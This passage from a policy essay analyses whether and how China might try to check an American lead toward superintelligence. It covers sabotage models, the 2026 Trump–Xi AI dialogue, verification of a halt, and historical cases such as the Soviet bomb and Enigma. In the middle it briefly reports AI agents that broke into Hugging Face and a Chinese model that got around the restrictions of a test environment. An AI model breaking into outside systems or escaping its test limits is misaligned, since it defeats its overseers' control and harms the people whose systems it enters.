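China would also have to know what was happening inside the laboratories. Delaney thinks China has capable spies, that American companies guard their secrets too poorly to keep them out, and that an acceleration would probably last months or years, long enough for China to notice. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary published by RAND, are much more worried about mistakes. They expect each side to watch the other with an intensity "verging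 on paranoia", and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mythos gives some support to both views. News of the model leaked after a month, but outsiders could not check how Anthropic had built it, and such uncertainty is dangerous when a government is deciding whether to start a war.

Some scholars think that the period of uncertainty is the main danger. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer, because it would shorten the time in which governments have to guess about each other. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. If Chinese leaders were close to believing that America was seeking dominance, an open race could also remove their last doubts.

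The most obvious reason for China to hold back is the risk of retaliation. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and an American president might treat an attack on data centres as an attack on the whole economy. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat of such an attack is credible, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is true of an attempt to cripple American AI as a whole, but a single project might depend on far fewer sites, and Delaney still considers computing power centralised enough to be vulnerable. He expects China to begin with cyberattacks, which governments already treat as a normal part of their rivalry, and so leave time for negotiations.

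If China started with a small attack that nobody could trace, it would run little risk of retaliation, but the Americans would also learn very little from it. Engineers who lost a month's work might blame faulty equipment and begin again, without realising that a foreign government had sent a warning. If China made its responsibility clear, the Americans would understand the warning but would also know whom to punish. Karl Mueller, a RAND strategist writing in the same collection as Kreps, describes a related problem for the defender, which can hardly deter covert attacks by threatening retaliation if it may not find out who carried them out.

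Progress could also resume after the attack. The United States could move its work underground or spread it over many sites, and a company that had lost a data centre would still have its researchers and probably copies of its models. Delaney answers that protecting or dispersing the work would take time and money, which might let China catch up. The Americans might also stop trusting AI systems they suspected China had tampered with.

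The attack condition can account for this objection. Let *p′* be the chance that the United States still achieves dominance after a successful attack. The benefit of attacking is then s × (p − p′) × V. With *p* at 0.9, *s* at 0.8 and *V* at 100, an attack that only lowers the chance of dominance to 0.7 prevents an expected loss of 16, which is less than the 20 China would lose by attacking. If the delay lets China catch up and lowers the chance to 0.2, the attack prevents an expected loss of 56. A six-month delay is therefore worth much more to a country that is seven months behind than to one that is three years behind. In late 2026, China was close enough for a delay to help, unless the American models that outsiders could not test were much further ahead.

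Mazarr also expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, unevenly across fields, rather than in a sudden leap, and he thinks many of its benefits will take years to reach the economy and the armed forces. If so, no single moment would justify an attack. The progress of 2026 supports him on unevenness, since Mythos was a much larger advance in hacking than in most other work. It gives less support to his expectation of a long transition, because AI also solved more famous mathematical problems in a few months than people had solved in decades. Factories, weapons and armies change more slowly than mathematics, but a government can fear its rival's new weapons before they are built.

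### RAND's study of preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which pressure for a preventive attack could lead to war, without assuming that any attack is likely. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

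The study uses four variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much it would cost, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to terms in the attack condition: the first to *p* and *V*, the second to *s*, and the third to *c*. The fourth covers both war and the fear that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger. This variable matters because a government has little reason to fear a country's growing strength if it expects that country to leave it alone.

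Some of these variables make China more likely to try to stop the American project, and others make it less likely. Official statements suggest that Chinese leaders expect the shift to be modest. China has skilled hackers but only a limited ability to strike the American mainland with conventional weapons, and an open attack could lead to nuclear war. The most concerning variable is the expectation of conflict. Many Chinese commentators already regard American chip controls as an attempt to hold their country down, and would easily believe that a stronger United States would go further.

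In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) reports that Burdette and Demelash find the risk highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for getting there first. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because governments that are behind can then hope to catch up.

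Clark sees a dilemma here. If experts convince political leaders that AI will transform the world, they may also convince them that a rival's project is worth attacking. Warning Beijing about the dangers of superintelligence carries the same risk. A Chinese leader who learned only that an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone might favour a slowdown. If he also concluded that a controlled one would put the United States in charge of the world, he would have two reasons to stop the American project.

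Burdette and Demelash also find that a country is more likely to attack in order to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A country that already has AGI knows the technology works, and might expect its AI to make an attack more effective and less dangerous to itself. The country that is behind has neither advantage. If this is right, China has more to fear from an American preventive attack than the United States has from a Chinese one. A former White House official has publicly urged American agencies to work out what intelligence would justify strikes on Chinese data centres. Remarks like this give Chinese leaders a reason to protect their own projects and to fear what the United States would do with a lead.

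Several RAND researchers have proposed ways to lower the risk of an attack. Mueller sorts the methods into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance or rewards. Protection lowers the attacker's chance of success, threats of retaliation increase the harm it expects to suffer, and reassurance makes it less afraid of what will happen if it does nothing. Burdette and Demelash favour scattered, well-protected data centres with spare capacity, so that no project depends on a few vulnerable sites. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose strengthening the American AI industry and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever builds AGI first. Mazarr would add a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI.

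These measures could raise the risk of an attack before they lowered it. If China thought that American data centres would be safe from attack in two years, it might conclude that it had to act within those two years or not at all. The United States would have to strengthen its defences before China became alarmed enough to act, or reassure China while it did so.

The formal models do not settle whether threats or restraint would prevail. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in its basic game and that the option of striking first adds instability. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI. As with the prisoner's dilemma between racing and restraint, the outcome depends heavily on how much each player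 fears the other and how much it fears the technology.

### The fear of being "trampled"

Patell and Guest use the term "trampling" for the worst outcome Chinese leaders might imagine, in which the United States exploits a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival. A government that expected this might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it, because it would see both as threats to its existence.

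Such a government would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use this advantage to trample others. In the attack condition, *p* is the probability that all three are true. Suppose Chinese leaders think each is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it. Then *p* is about 51 per cent, and with *s* at 0.8, *V* at 100 and *c* at 20, the condition is easily met. If the United States could persuade them that the chance of its wanting to trample China was 35 per cent, *p* would fall to about 22 per cent and the condition would no longer be met, even though they would still think American dominance quite likely. This is why Patell and Guest consider restraint worth trying even if complete reassurance is impossible.

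The paper acknowledges that American promises may not reassure China. A promise made today may mean little after a huge increase in American power, when the United States would gain far more by breaking it and other countries could do far less to punish it. American intentions could also change after an election, or because leaders began to enjoy power they had never had before. In the paper's example of AlphaGo, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. A president who truthfully said that the government had no plan to dominate anybody would therefore still have to reassure Beijing about American companies.

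Patell and Guest model these difficulties as a formal game. Only the stronger country knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It signals its intentions, and the weaker country chooses whether to attack. If the weaker country doesn't attack, the stronger one gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Without a useful signal, the weaker country attacks when the chance that its rival is aggressive, multiplied by the loss from domination, exceeds the loss from conflict. This is the attack condition when success is certain. If the loss from domination is 100 and the loss from conflict is 20, a 21 per cent chance that America is aggressive would be enough for China to attack.

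Spending a lot of money on a peaceful gesture does not reassure a rival in this game. An aggressive country gains even more than a restrained one by avoiding a war before it becomes dominant, so it would pay for the same gesture and dominate its rival later. A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. For example, reputational damage worth 100 would not deter an aggressive government that valued domination at 1,000.

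The United States could try to reassure China without a treaty, for example by having developers instruct their models to respect other countries' sovereignty. More speculatively, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country that could seize them if the United States broke its word. The problem with both ideas is that China would have to check that no other models or chips existed. The second would also require Washington to give up control of some of its most valuable assets, which Patell and Guest think is very unlikely at present.

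Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing for a decisive advantage gives others an incentive to start a preventive war, especially if the leader cannot credibly promise restraint. On this view, American plans that describe AI as a way to win permanently add to the danger. President Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI, wins" gave Chinese readers little reason to think that losing would be bearable.

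Their military advisers might still reassure them somewhat. In a 2025 essay from the same collection as Kreps and Mueller's, Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons create. An attacker could never fully test a plan to destroy another country's entire arsenal, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its command systems off the internet or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a country with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon therefore thinks AGI is unlikely to create the most extreme form of the commitment problem between nuclear powers.

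If Chinese leaders agree with him, they have much less reason to attack, since their missiles would protect the country's survival whatever happened in American laboratories. They might still fear economic decline or subversion, which nuclear weapons cannot easily prevent. As Mueller points out, leaders in a crisis act on what they believe. A false rumour that American AI could find every Chinese missile submarine would be as dangerous as the real ability.

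### What Chinese strategists have said

There is little evidence that China is considering any of this. The closest published discussion is the PLA Daily article on AGI by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who warned of the advantage of striking first but did not propose attacking American laboratories. The other military writers RAND reviewed wrote little even about escalation.

The minister of state security, whose agents would probably take part in any sabotage, did not publicly raise the possibility of sabotage when he warned about Mythos. Mazarr notes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not expect a profound strategic disadvantage soon, and think that applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. A government with this view would put *p* near the bottom of the range in the attack condition.

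However, published texts are a poor guide to covert plans. A government that intended to sabotage American AI would be unlikely to discuss it in a newspaper, while one that wanted to deter the Americans by threatening sabotage would have to tell them somehow. China has made no such threat in the official statements of 2026 described earlier. This is evidence against the claim that MAIM already restrains the United States, because Washington cannot respond to a red line it has never heard of, but it is much weaker evidence against the possibility of a secret attack.

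There is better evidence that China could carry out some forms of sabotage. In 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had gained access to the networks of essential services in the United States, apparently to prepare for a crisis. Patell and Guest suggest in a footnote that such groups may already be able to cut the power to important military data centres. Volt Typhoon's access was more likely meant for a war over Taiwan, and nothing about it points to a plan against AI companies in particular.

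A conflict over Taiwan could also affect whether and how China tries to stop the American project. Delaney observes that further attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over the island. Much of the danger to China in such an attack is that it could start a war, which would matter less to a government already fighting one. Taiwan's factories also make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a blockade could hold back future American data centres but would not affect existing ones. A chip shortage would therefore do little to help a Chinese government that expected superintelligence within months. A government that expected it in several years might find the shortage more useful than any attack on a laboratory, though it would also lose the Taiwanese chips that its own companies use.

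## Responding by negotiation

A government that fears a rival's lead can also bargain over it. Talks are much cheaper than a crash programme and less dangerous than sabotage, so China can negotiate whatever its leaders believe about superintelligence. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

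### China's proposals to the world

China aims its plans for governing AI largely at developing countries. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, China announced the organisation's establishment and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses.

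Xiao Qian, vice-dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, writes in Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) that some countries guard AI as a strategic asset, using export controls and alliances, while China treats it as a global public good. In Xiao's account, China wants to spread AI through open models and training, and wants the United Nations to give poorer countries an equal say in the rules. Xiao also asks the United States and China to discuss safety standards, risk evaluation and crisis communication, arguing that no country can manage loss of control or AI-enabled cyberattacks alone. None of these proposals would limit how capable a laboratory may make its models.

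The Trump administration rejects any global rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the Washington summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. For now, then, the United States and China can only make bilateral deals.

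### Three summits and two sets of records

At the May summit, China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun calling the two countries the "two leading AI powers". At talks in Chengdu in July, China made no concrete promise on distillation.

In mid-September the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI while preparing for Xi's visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this their first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had held one with China in Geneva in 2024. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents. On 24 September, with Xi already in the country, Trump said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly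 where it is" and that China did too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026).

The White House published its account of the Washington summit in a fact sheet, and the Chinese government published its own in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI was seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The American account of the Shenzhen meeting comes mainly from remarks by Trump and Bessent, and the Chinese account comes from an official report.

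| Meeting and subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington: regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next by November | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next in November |
| Washington: incidents | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| Washington: terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No agreement listed |
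| Shenzhen: limits on AI | "Minimum guardrails", but no global regulation | The two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| Shenzhen: military AI | People should always take part in military decisions that use AI | Not mentioned |

The Washington accounts of the dialogue and the channel are almost identical except that one uses "AI" where the other uses "SI", so officials probably negotiated one text and each government inserted its own term. The agreement contained little detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither government has explained which incidents would require an alert. If the channel had existed in July, the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face might have required a message to Beijing, or it might not have counted because no Chinese network was involved.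 The governments also have not announced who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent had predicted more than "minimum guardrails". In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The guardrails appear in a brief account by a news aggregator, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which doesn't list them. Trump also told the gathering in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation.

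The military promise would be the most important result if it were firm. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a television interview on 20 November in which Bessent described a much broader agreement. But the Chinese report contains only Xi's general remark about human control. Because the Chinese government hasn't published this broader agreement, a Chinese officer who wanted to keep people in charge of a weapon could not cite it.

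### "Super Intelligence": recognition or courtesy?

When asked on 26 September about the new American name for AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China attached importance to the American position and respected "their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The word "their" seems inconsistent with the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on the name. But the spokesperson left room for a change, adding that AI was still advancing and that countries could seek consensus as it did.

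Beijing had not adopted the name two months later. In Xinhua's Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi talks about 人工智能, the ordinary word for AI, while Trump proposes cooperation on 超级智能, "super intelligence". The editors evidently treated the name as Trump's.

China's response was therefore a courtesy. Even if Xi had adopted the term, that would have been weak evidence that he took artificial superintelligence seriously, because the American government uses the term for all AI. A government that did take it seriously might even prefer to keep a separate word for it. BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence with strong interest in Shenzhen but did not define it, so outsiders can't tell whether they talked about machines far more intelligent than people or about AI in general. Xi would give better evidence of recognition if he made a speech that used 超级人工智能,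 the less ambiguous term that People's Daily used in January, and discussed who might build it first.

### What China may want

Chinese leaders may sincerely fear a danger that both countries share. An incident channel would help them if an American agent got loose, and at least one Chinese model has also got around the restrictions of a test environment. Xi's words are poor evidence of such fear, though, because the phrase he used in Shenzhen about keeping AI always under human control had already appeared in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, well before the incidents of 2026.

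Chinese leaders may instead hope to slow the United States down while Chinese companies catch up. If so, we would expect them to press for limits on training the most advanced models, where China is behind, but they have made no such proposal in public. Beijing rejected Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown, but that proposal would have preserved the American lead, so the rejection doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a more equal offer. China does want fewer American restrictions, which would help it catch up without slowing the United States.

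China's desire for international standing best explains its public proposals. Offering training places and free models is a cheap way to gain goodwill from other countries, and founding an international organisation would give China influence over the rules. The same desire could also help explain the talks with Washington, where China appears as one of two equal AI powers.

The motives can coexist, and different officials may hold different ones. Some future events would help to tell which is strongest:

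- If a Chinese model caused a serious accident and Beijing warned Washington before journalists found out, that would point to fear of a shared danger, since a government protecting its image would keep quiet. So would limits on Chinese companies' own most advanced training, imposed without waiting for a treaty.
- If China proposed a cap on large training runs but asked for an exemption as a developing country, it would probably be trying to slow the Americans.
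- If it made every safety measure conditional on chip sales, it would probably care more about catching up than about safety.
- If it kept announcing programmes at large conferences but showed little interest in inspections or technical work out of public view, it would probably be seeking standing.

A change of negotiators would also be informative. Trade officials handled AI in September, which makes it easy to bargain over safety and chips together. If Beijing handed the talks to its intelligence service or its top science commission, it would be treating AI as a danger in its own right. So far, China's public conduct looks most like an attempt to gain status, and too little is known about the private talks to judge them.

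### Mistrust and verification

American officials are reluctant to trust Chinese promises about AI because they think Chinese companies are stealing American AI. Chinese officials resent the United States for tightening its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and many Chinese analysts already suspected that American talk of a slowdown was a way to hold China back.

Edemilson Paraná describes a self-reinforcing cycle in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. American restrictions push China to rely on its own technology, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs more restrictions, even if neither government wants the rivalry to escalate.

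Mistrust could make even the incident channel hard to use. A government that reports an accident tells its rival what its models can do, and perhaps which of its networks are weak. The rival may wonder whether the accident was really a failed weapons test.

A halt in AI development would require far more trust, or far better checks. Each government would need evidence that the other had no large undeclared data centres, that the declared ones were serving customers and not training new models, and that nobody was making progress with a few chips and a better algorithm. Inspectors would probably need access to the chips, or to records of their use, to tell whether they were training models or serving customers. They might not be able to detect small-scale research.

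Both governments would have to reveal things they would rather hide. China would have to declare how many AI chips its factories make and how many American chips its companies have smuggled in. The United States would have to let foreign inspectors into laboratories that it says China has been stealing from.

Inspectors would also have to work fast. Suppose both countries agree to stop, but one secretly continues, using AI that makes its research four times as fast. It would gain two years of ordinary progress if inspectors took six months to discover this, but only four months if they took one month.

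The promise about military AI would be even harder to verify. An outsider can't tell from a missile strike whether a person approved it, and an army could remove the approval step by changing the software. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

### Who would gain from a mutual halt?

A country that is behind seems to have the most to gain from a halt. In the earlier example, a fourfold acceleration in American research turned a seven-month gap into 28 months of ordinary progress. A halt beforehand would have kept the gap at seven months. Chinese companies could keep using existing models in factories and offices, where the government has focused most of its effort.

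But a halt would also preserve the American advantage. American companies would keep their better models, including those they have never released, and perhaps ten times as much compute to run them on. If the agreement later collapsed, they would resume development with a lead. China would have to accept second place for as long as the halt lasted, and probably chip controls too, unless it could bargain them away.

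The prospects for a treaty therefore depend heavily on what the two countries would have to stop. A freeze would require both to stop training better models immediately, which would preserve the American lead. Under a ceiling, both could continue up to an agreed level of capability. If that level were set by the best American model on the day of signing, Chinese companies could keep working until they matched it, perhaps within a year. China would prefer the ceiling and the United States the freeze, so they could fail to agree on a treaty even if both believed superintelligence was dangerous.

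China's choice can be written as a simple comparison. Let *F* be the value to China of a frozen second place, *A* the value of drawing level with the United States, and *D* the value of being left far behind. Let *q* be the chance that China draws level if both countries continue, and *d* the chance that continuing ends in a catastrophe worth nothing to anyone. China should prefer a freeze when

F > (1 − d) × [qA + (1 − q)D].

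In an illustrative case, *F* is 5, *A* is 10 and *D* is 0. If Chinese leaders see no danger of catastrophe, they should accept a freeze only if they think their chance of catching up is below 50 per cent. If they put that chance at 60 per cent, they should refuse, because continuing is worth 6 and a freeze is worth 5. A 20 per cent chance of catastrophe would lower the value of continuing to 4.8, making the freeze slightly better.

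A confident fast follower would be much harder to persuade. It might set *D* at 6, because even a distant second place would give it better AI than it has now. With the chance of drawing level still at 60 per cent, continuing would be worth 8.4, and a freeze would look better only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 40 per cent. The belief that China can safely come second has probably helped to keep Beijing from racing, but it also gives Beijing little reason to bargain for a halt.

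## How other powers responded to a rival's technological lead

Other governments have had to judge a rival's technology from outside, as Beijing now has to judge American AI. Historians can date most steps in their responses: when the first signal arrived, when leaders believed it, when they decided to act, and when their country had the capability it wanted. Some governments lost years because they doubted what they had been told, others because they couldn't build what they wanted, and a few responded to leads that did not exist.

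### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet physicists worked out early that an atomic bomb might be possible. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, says that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of nuclear explosive. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published openly. Germany's invasion in June 1941 stopped their work before they could publish.

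The next signal came from a Soviet agent in London, who passed Moscow a British government committee's report. The committee had concluded in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Holloway dates the report's arrival to October, while Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises his book, puts the first news of the British decision in September. The Soviet government did not act on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that his British agents' material was too good to be true.

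Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the armed forces, reached the same conclusion without access to secret information. He noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics and inferred that the work had become secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, warning that if the West built a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books, doubted that the letter would have been enough without the spies' reports, which by then also covered a German project. Flyorov's inference shows that an outsider can detect secret work when publication stops, but it may not have changed any decision.

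On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to resume uranium research and report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge. According to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), he began with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 roubles. In 1944 his laboratory had 100 staff, including support workers, while the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. Kurchatov knew how far behind he was because he had read stolen reports. In September 1944 he told Beria that the effort abroad was on a scale never seen in the history of science and that the Soviet situation was "completely unsatisfactory" (Kurchatov, 1944, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*).

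Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of this laboratory, credit the Soviet leaders with strategic foresight in 1942, but their own staff figures better fit Holloway's less flattering view. The war explains only part of the delay. In May 1945, with Germany beaten, Beria and Kurchatov still asked Stalin for only about 400 more people. Beria also remained distrustful. Carnegie Quarterly reports that a KGB officer later recalled that Beria suspected the enemy of luring the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on "work which had no future".

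By the summer of 1945, agents had told Moscow that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around 10 July, six days before the actual test. Stalin therefore knew that the weapon was worth researching and that the United States was ahead. He apparently didn't grasp how that lead would change the balance of power until the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bomb fell on Hiroshima, Stalin signed an edict creating a nine-member Special Committee under Beria. *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, gives the committee its own staff and budget, forbids other organisations to interfere with the atomic project or ask about it, and puts Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence on atomic bombs. An outsider who read the edict would have seen almost every sign of a crash programme, but it was top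 secret.

In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic bomb project, to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, even though the country had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, including about 200,000 who mined uranium in Eastern Europe. Uranium was the worst bottleneck, because in August 1945 nobody knew where the Soviet Union would get enough. Soviet scientists had found 100 tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov thought this saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

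Kurchatov first promised a Soviet bomb for 1947 but tested one on 29 August 1949, using a design that the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied from Los Alamos in 1945. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that espionage saved about a year. Holloway suggests two or three, because he thinks the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Kurchatov's team still had to check the plans, find the uranium and build the reactors, one of which then broke down for a year.

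Stalin made catching up with the American atomic bomb his highest priority in 1945, but in public he pretended not to be impressed. He told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, and his diplomats put atomic energy at the bottom of their agendas. Internally, Soviet officials called the bomb "Problem Number One". A foreign analyst who relied on Stalin's public statements would have concluded that he had not recognised the American lead. This is a good reason to read little into Chinese officials' silence about American superintelligence.

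Holloway also doubts that an earlier or franker American approach would have changed Stalin's mind. In his account, Stalin saw the danger in the American monopoly, not in the bomb itself, so he wanted a Soviet bomb whatever Washington told him. When the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, he suspected the plan was meant to make the monopoly permanent. A country that is behind in AI has the same reason to distrust a freeze.

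### What German physicists failed to notice

Germany had better reason than the Soviet Union to expect an American bomb, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and its army was running a uranium project by 1939. From July 1945, the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recorded them with hidden microphones. *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* (German History in Documents and Images, 1945) covers both the evening they heard about Hiroshima and the next day.

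Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent of them, said he didn't believe a word of the report. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, had not expected a bomb for another twenty years. They accepted that the report was true only after the nine o'clock radio news.

The German scientists then began to remember clues. Hahn could tell that the Americans were interested from the scientific papers that two American colleagues sent him until 1940. That same year, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker received a letter from an acquaintance who said he was separating isotopes with General Electric. Separating isotopes is the hardest step in making a uranium bomb, so an American company paying for it deserved attention. Neither man had concluded from these clues that the Americans were working on a bomb.

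Gottstein writes that by 1941 the German physicist Werner Heisenberg thought a bomb feasible in principle but beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' means too. The Nazi leadership accepted this. In June 1942 the physicists told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a bomb would take at least three to five years. The estimate was sensible for Germany, but they had also applied it to the United States, which had far more money, electricity and engineers and was not being bombed. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg admitted that they would not have had the courage to ask their government for 120,000 workers, and they had evidently not considered that somebody in another country might ask for that many and get them.

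Pride had the same effect as the false estimate. According to Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics*, the Germans believed they were far ahead of the Allies in nuclear research. Scientists who think they lead their field will assume that no one else has solved a problem they couldn't solve.

The German physicists continued to underestimate their rivals after Hiroshima. The next day Weizsäcker read in a newspaper that the Allies could not control atomic energy, and inferred that they had no reactor. He expected history to record that Germany had built a working reactor while the Americans built "this ghastly weapon of war". In fact, Enrico Fermi's team had started a reactor in Chicago in December 1942, and the German one had never worked. Weizsäcker and a colleague also judged that the Russians would need at least ten years to get a bomb, but they needed only four.

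The transcripts are less reliable on what the scientists had told their government. On the first evening, Heisenberg said that an official had asked him about a year earlier whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and that he had answered no "with complete conviction". The next day he said that an SS officer had asked him in July 1944 whether an American bomb was possible, and that he had said it was absolutely possible. These may have been two conversations, or he may have been embellishing. If he did give both answers, German leaders could have found expert support for either belief.

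### Enigma and the arithmetic of security

Germany went even longer without noticing that the Allies were reading its messages. The German forces enciphered their radio traffic with the Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians first broke it in 1932, and British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German air force messages from 1940 and naval ones from 1941.

The Germans based their confidence on a correct calculation. An operator of the army's machine chose three rotors from five and their order, which gave 60 possibilities. He set each rotor to one of 26 positions, which gave 26 × 26 × 26, or 17,576, combinations. The plugboard could swap ten pairs of letters in about 150 million million ways. Multiplying these gives about 159 million million million settings, far too many for anybody to try.

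But instead of trying them all, the codebreakers guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, such as a weather report's standard opening, and used a machine to look for rotor settings at which that phrase led to no contradictions. The test dealt with almost all of the plugboard's possibilities at once, so the machine had to run through only 60 × 17,576 rotor settings, or about a million. The Germans had calculated how hard Enigma would be to break by assuming that their enemies would try every possibility.

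Germany had many signs that the British were reading its naval cipher. Within a few weeks in June 1941, the Royal Navy found most of the supply ships that Germany had sent into the Atlantic to support the battleship *Bismarck*. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, repeatedly asked whether the cipher was safe. Naval communications experts investigated, assured him that it was, and blamed the losses on spies, direction-finding and radar. Radar was in fact helping the Allies to sink submarines, which made the wrong explanation hard to disprove. The British also hid their codebreaking by sending aircraft to "discover" ships whose positions they already knew.

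The German navy's one successful precaution was to add a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines in February 1942, which stopped Bletchley Park from reading their messages until December. The navy made this change without recognising the Allied lead, and lost the benefit because it was never suspicious enough to keep changing the system. Germany did not discover the codebreaking before its defeat, and most of the public learned of it only in 1974.

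The experts who reassured Dönitz were also responsible for the cipher. A Chinese official who has promised his superiors that China can safely follow the Americans is in a similar position, because telling them that the lead had become dangerous would mean admitting his own mistake.

### Sputnik

The American government, by contrast, expected Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) shows from declassified records that the government had been warned, although much of the American public concluded that the launch had surprised it. Ryan and Keeley write for the CIA's own journal and have a reason to defend the agency, but the warnings they cite are in documents dated before the launch.

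In September 1954 Richard Bissell, a CIA official, advised his superiors that a satellite was almost certainly feasible within three years and that the United States and the Soviet Union were about equally capable of launching one. US intelligence estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could do it by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do it that year. According to the CIA, its scientific analysts reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent.

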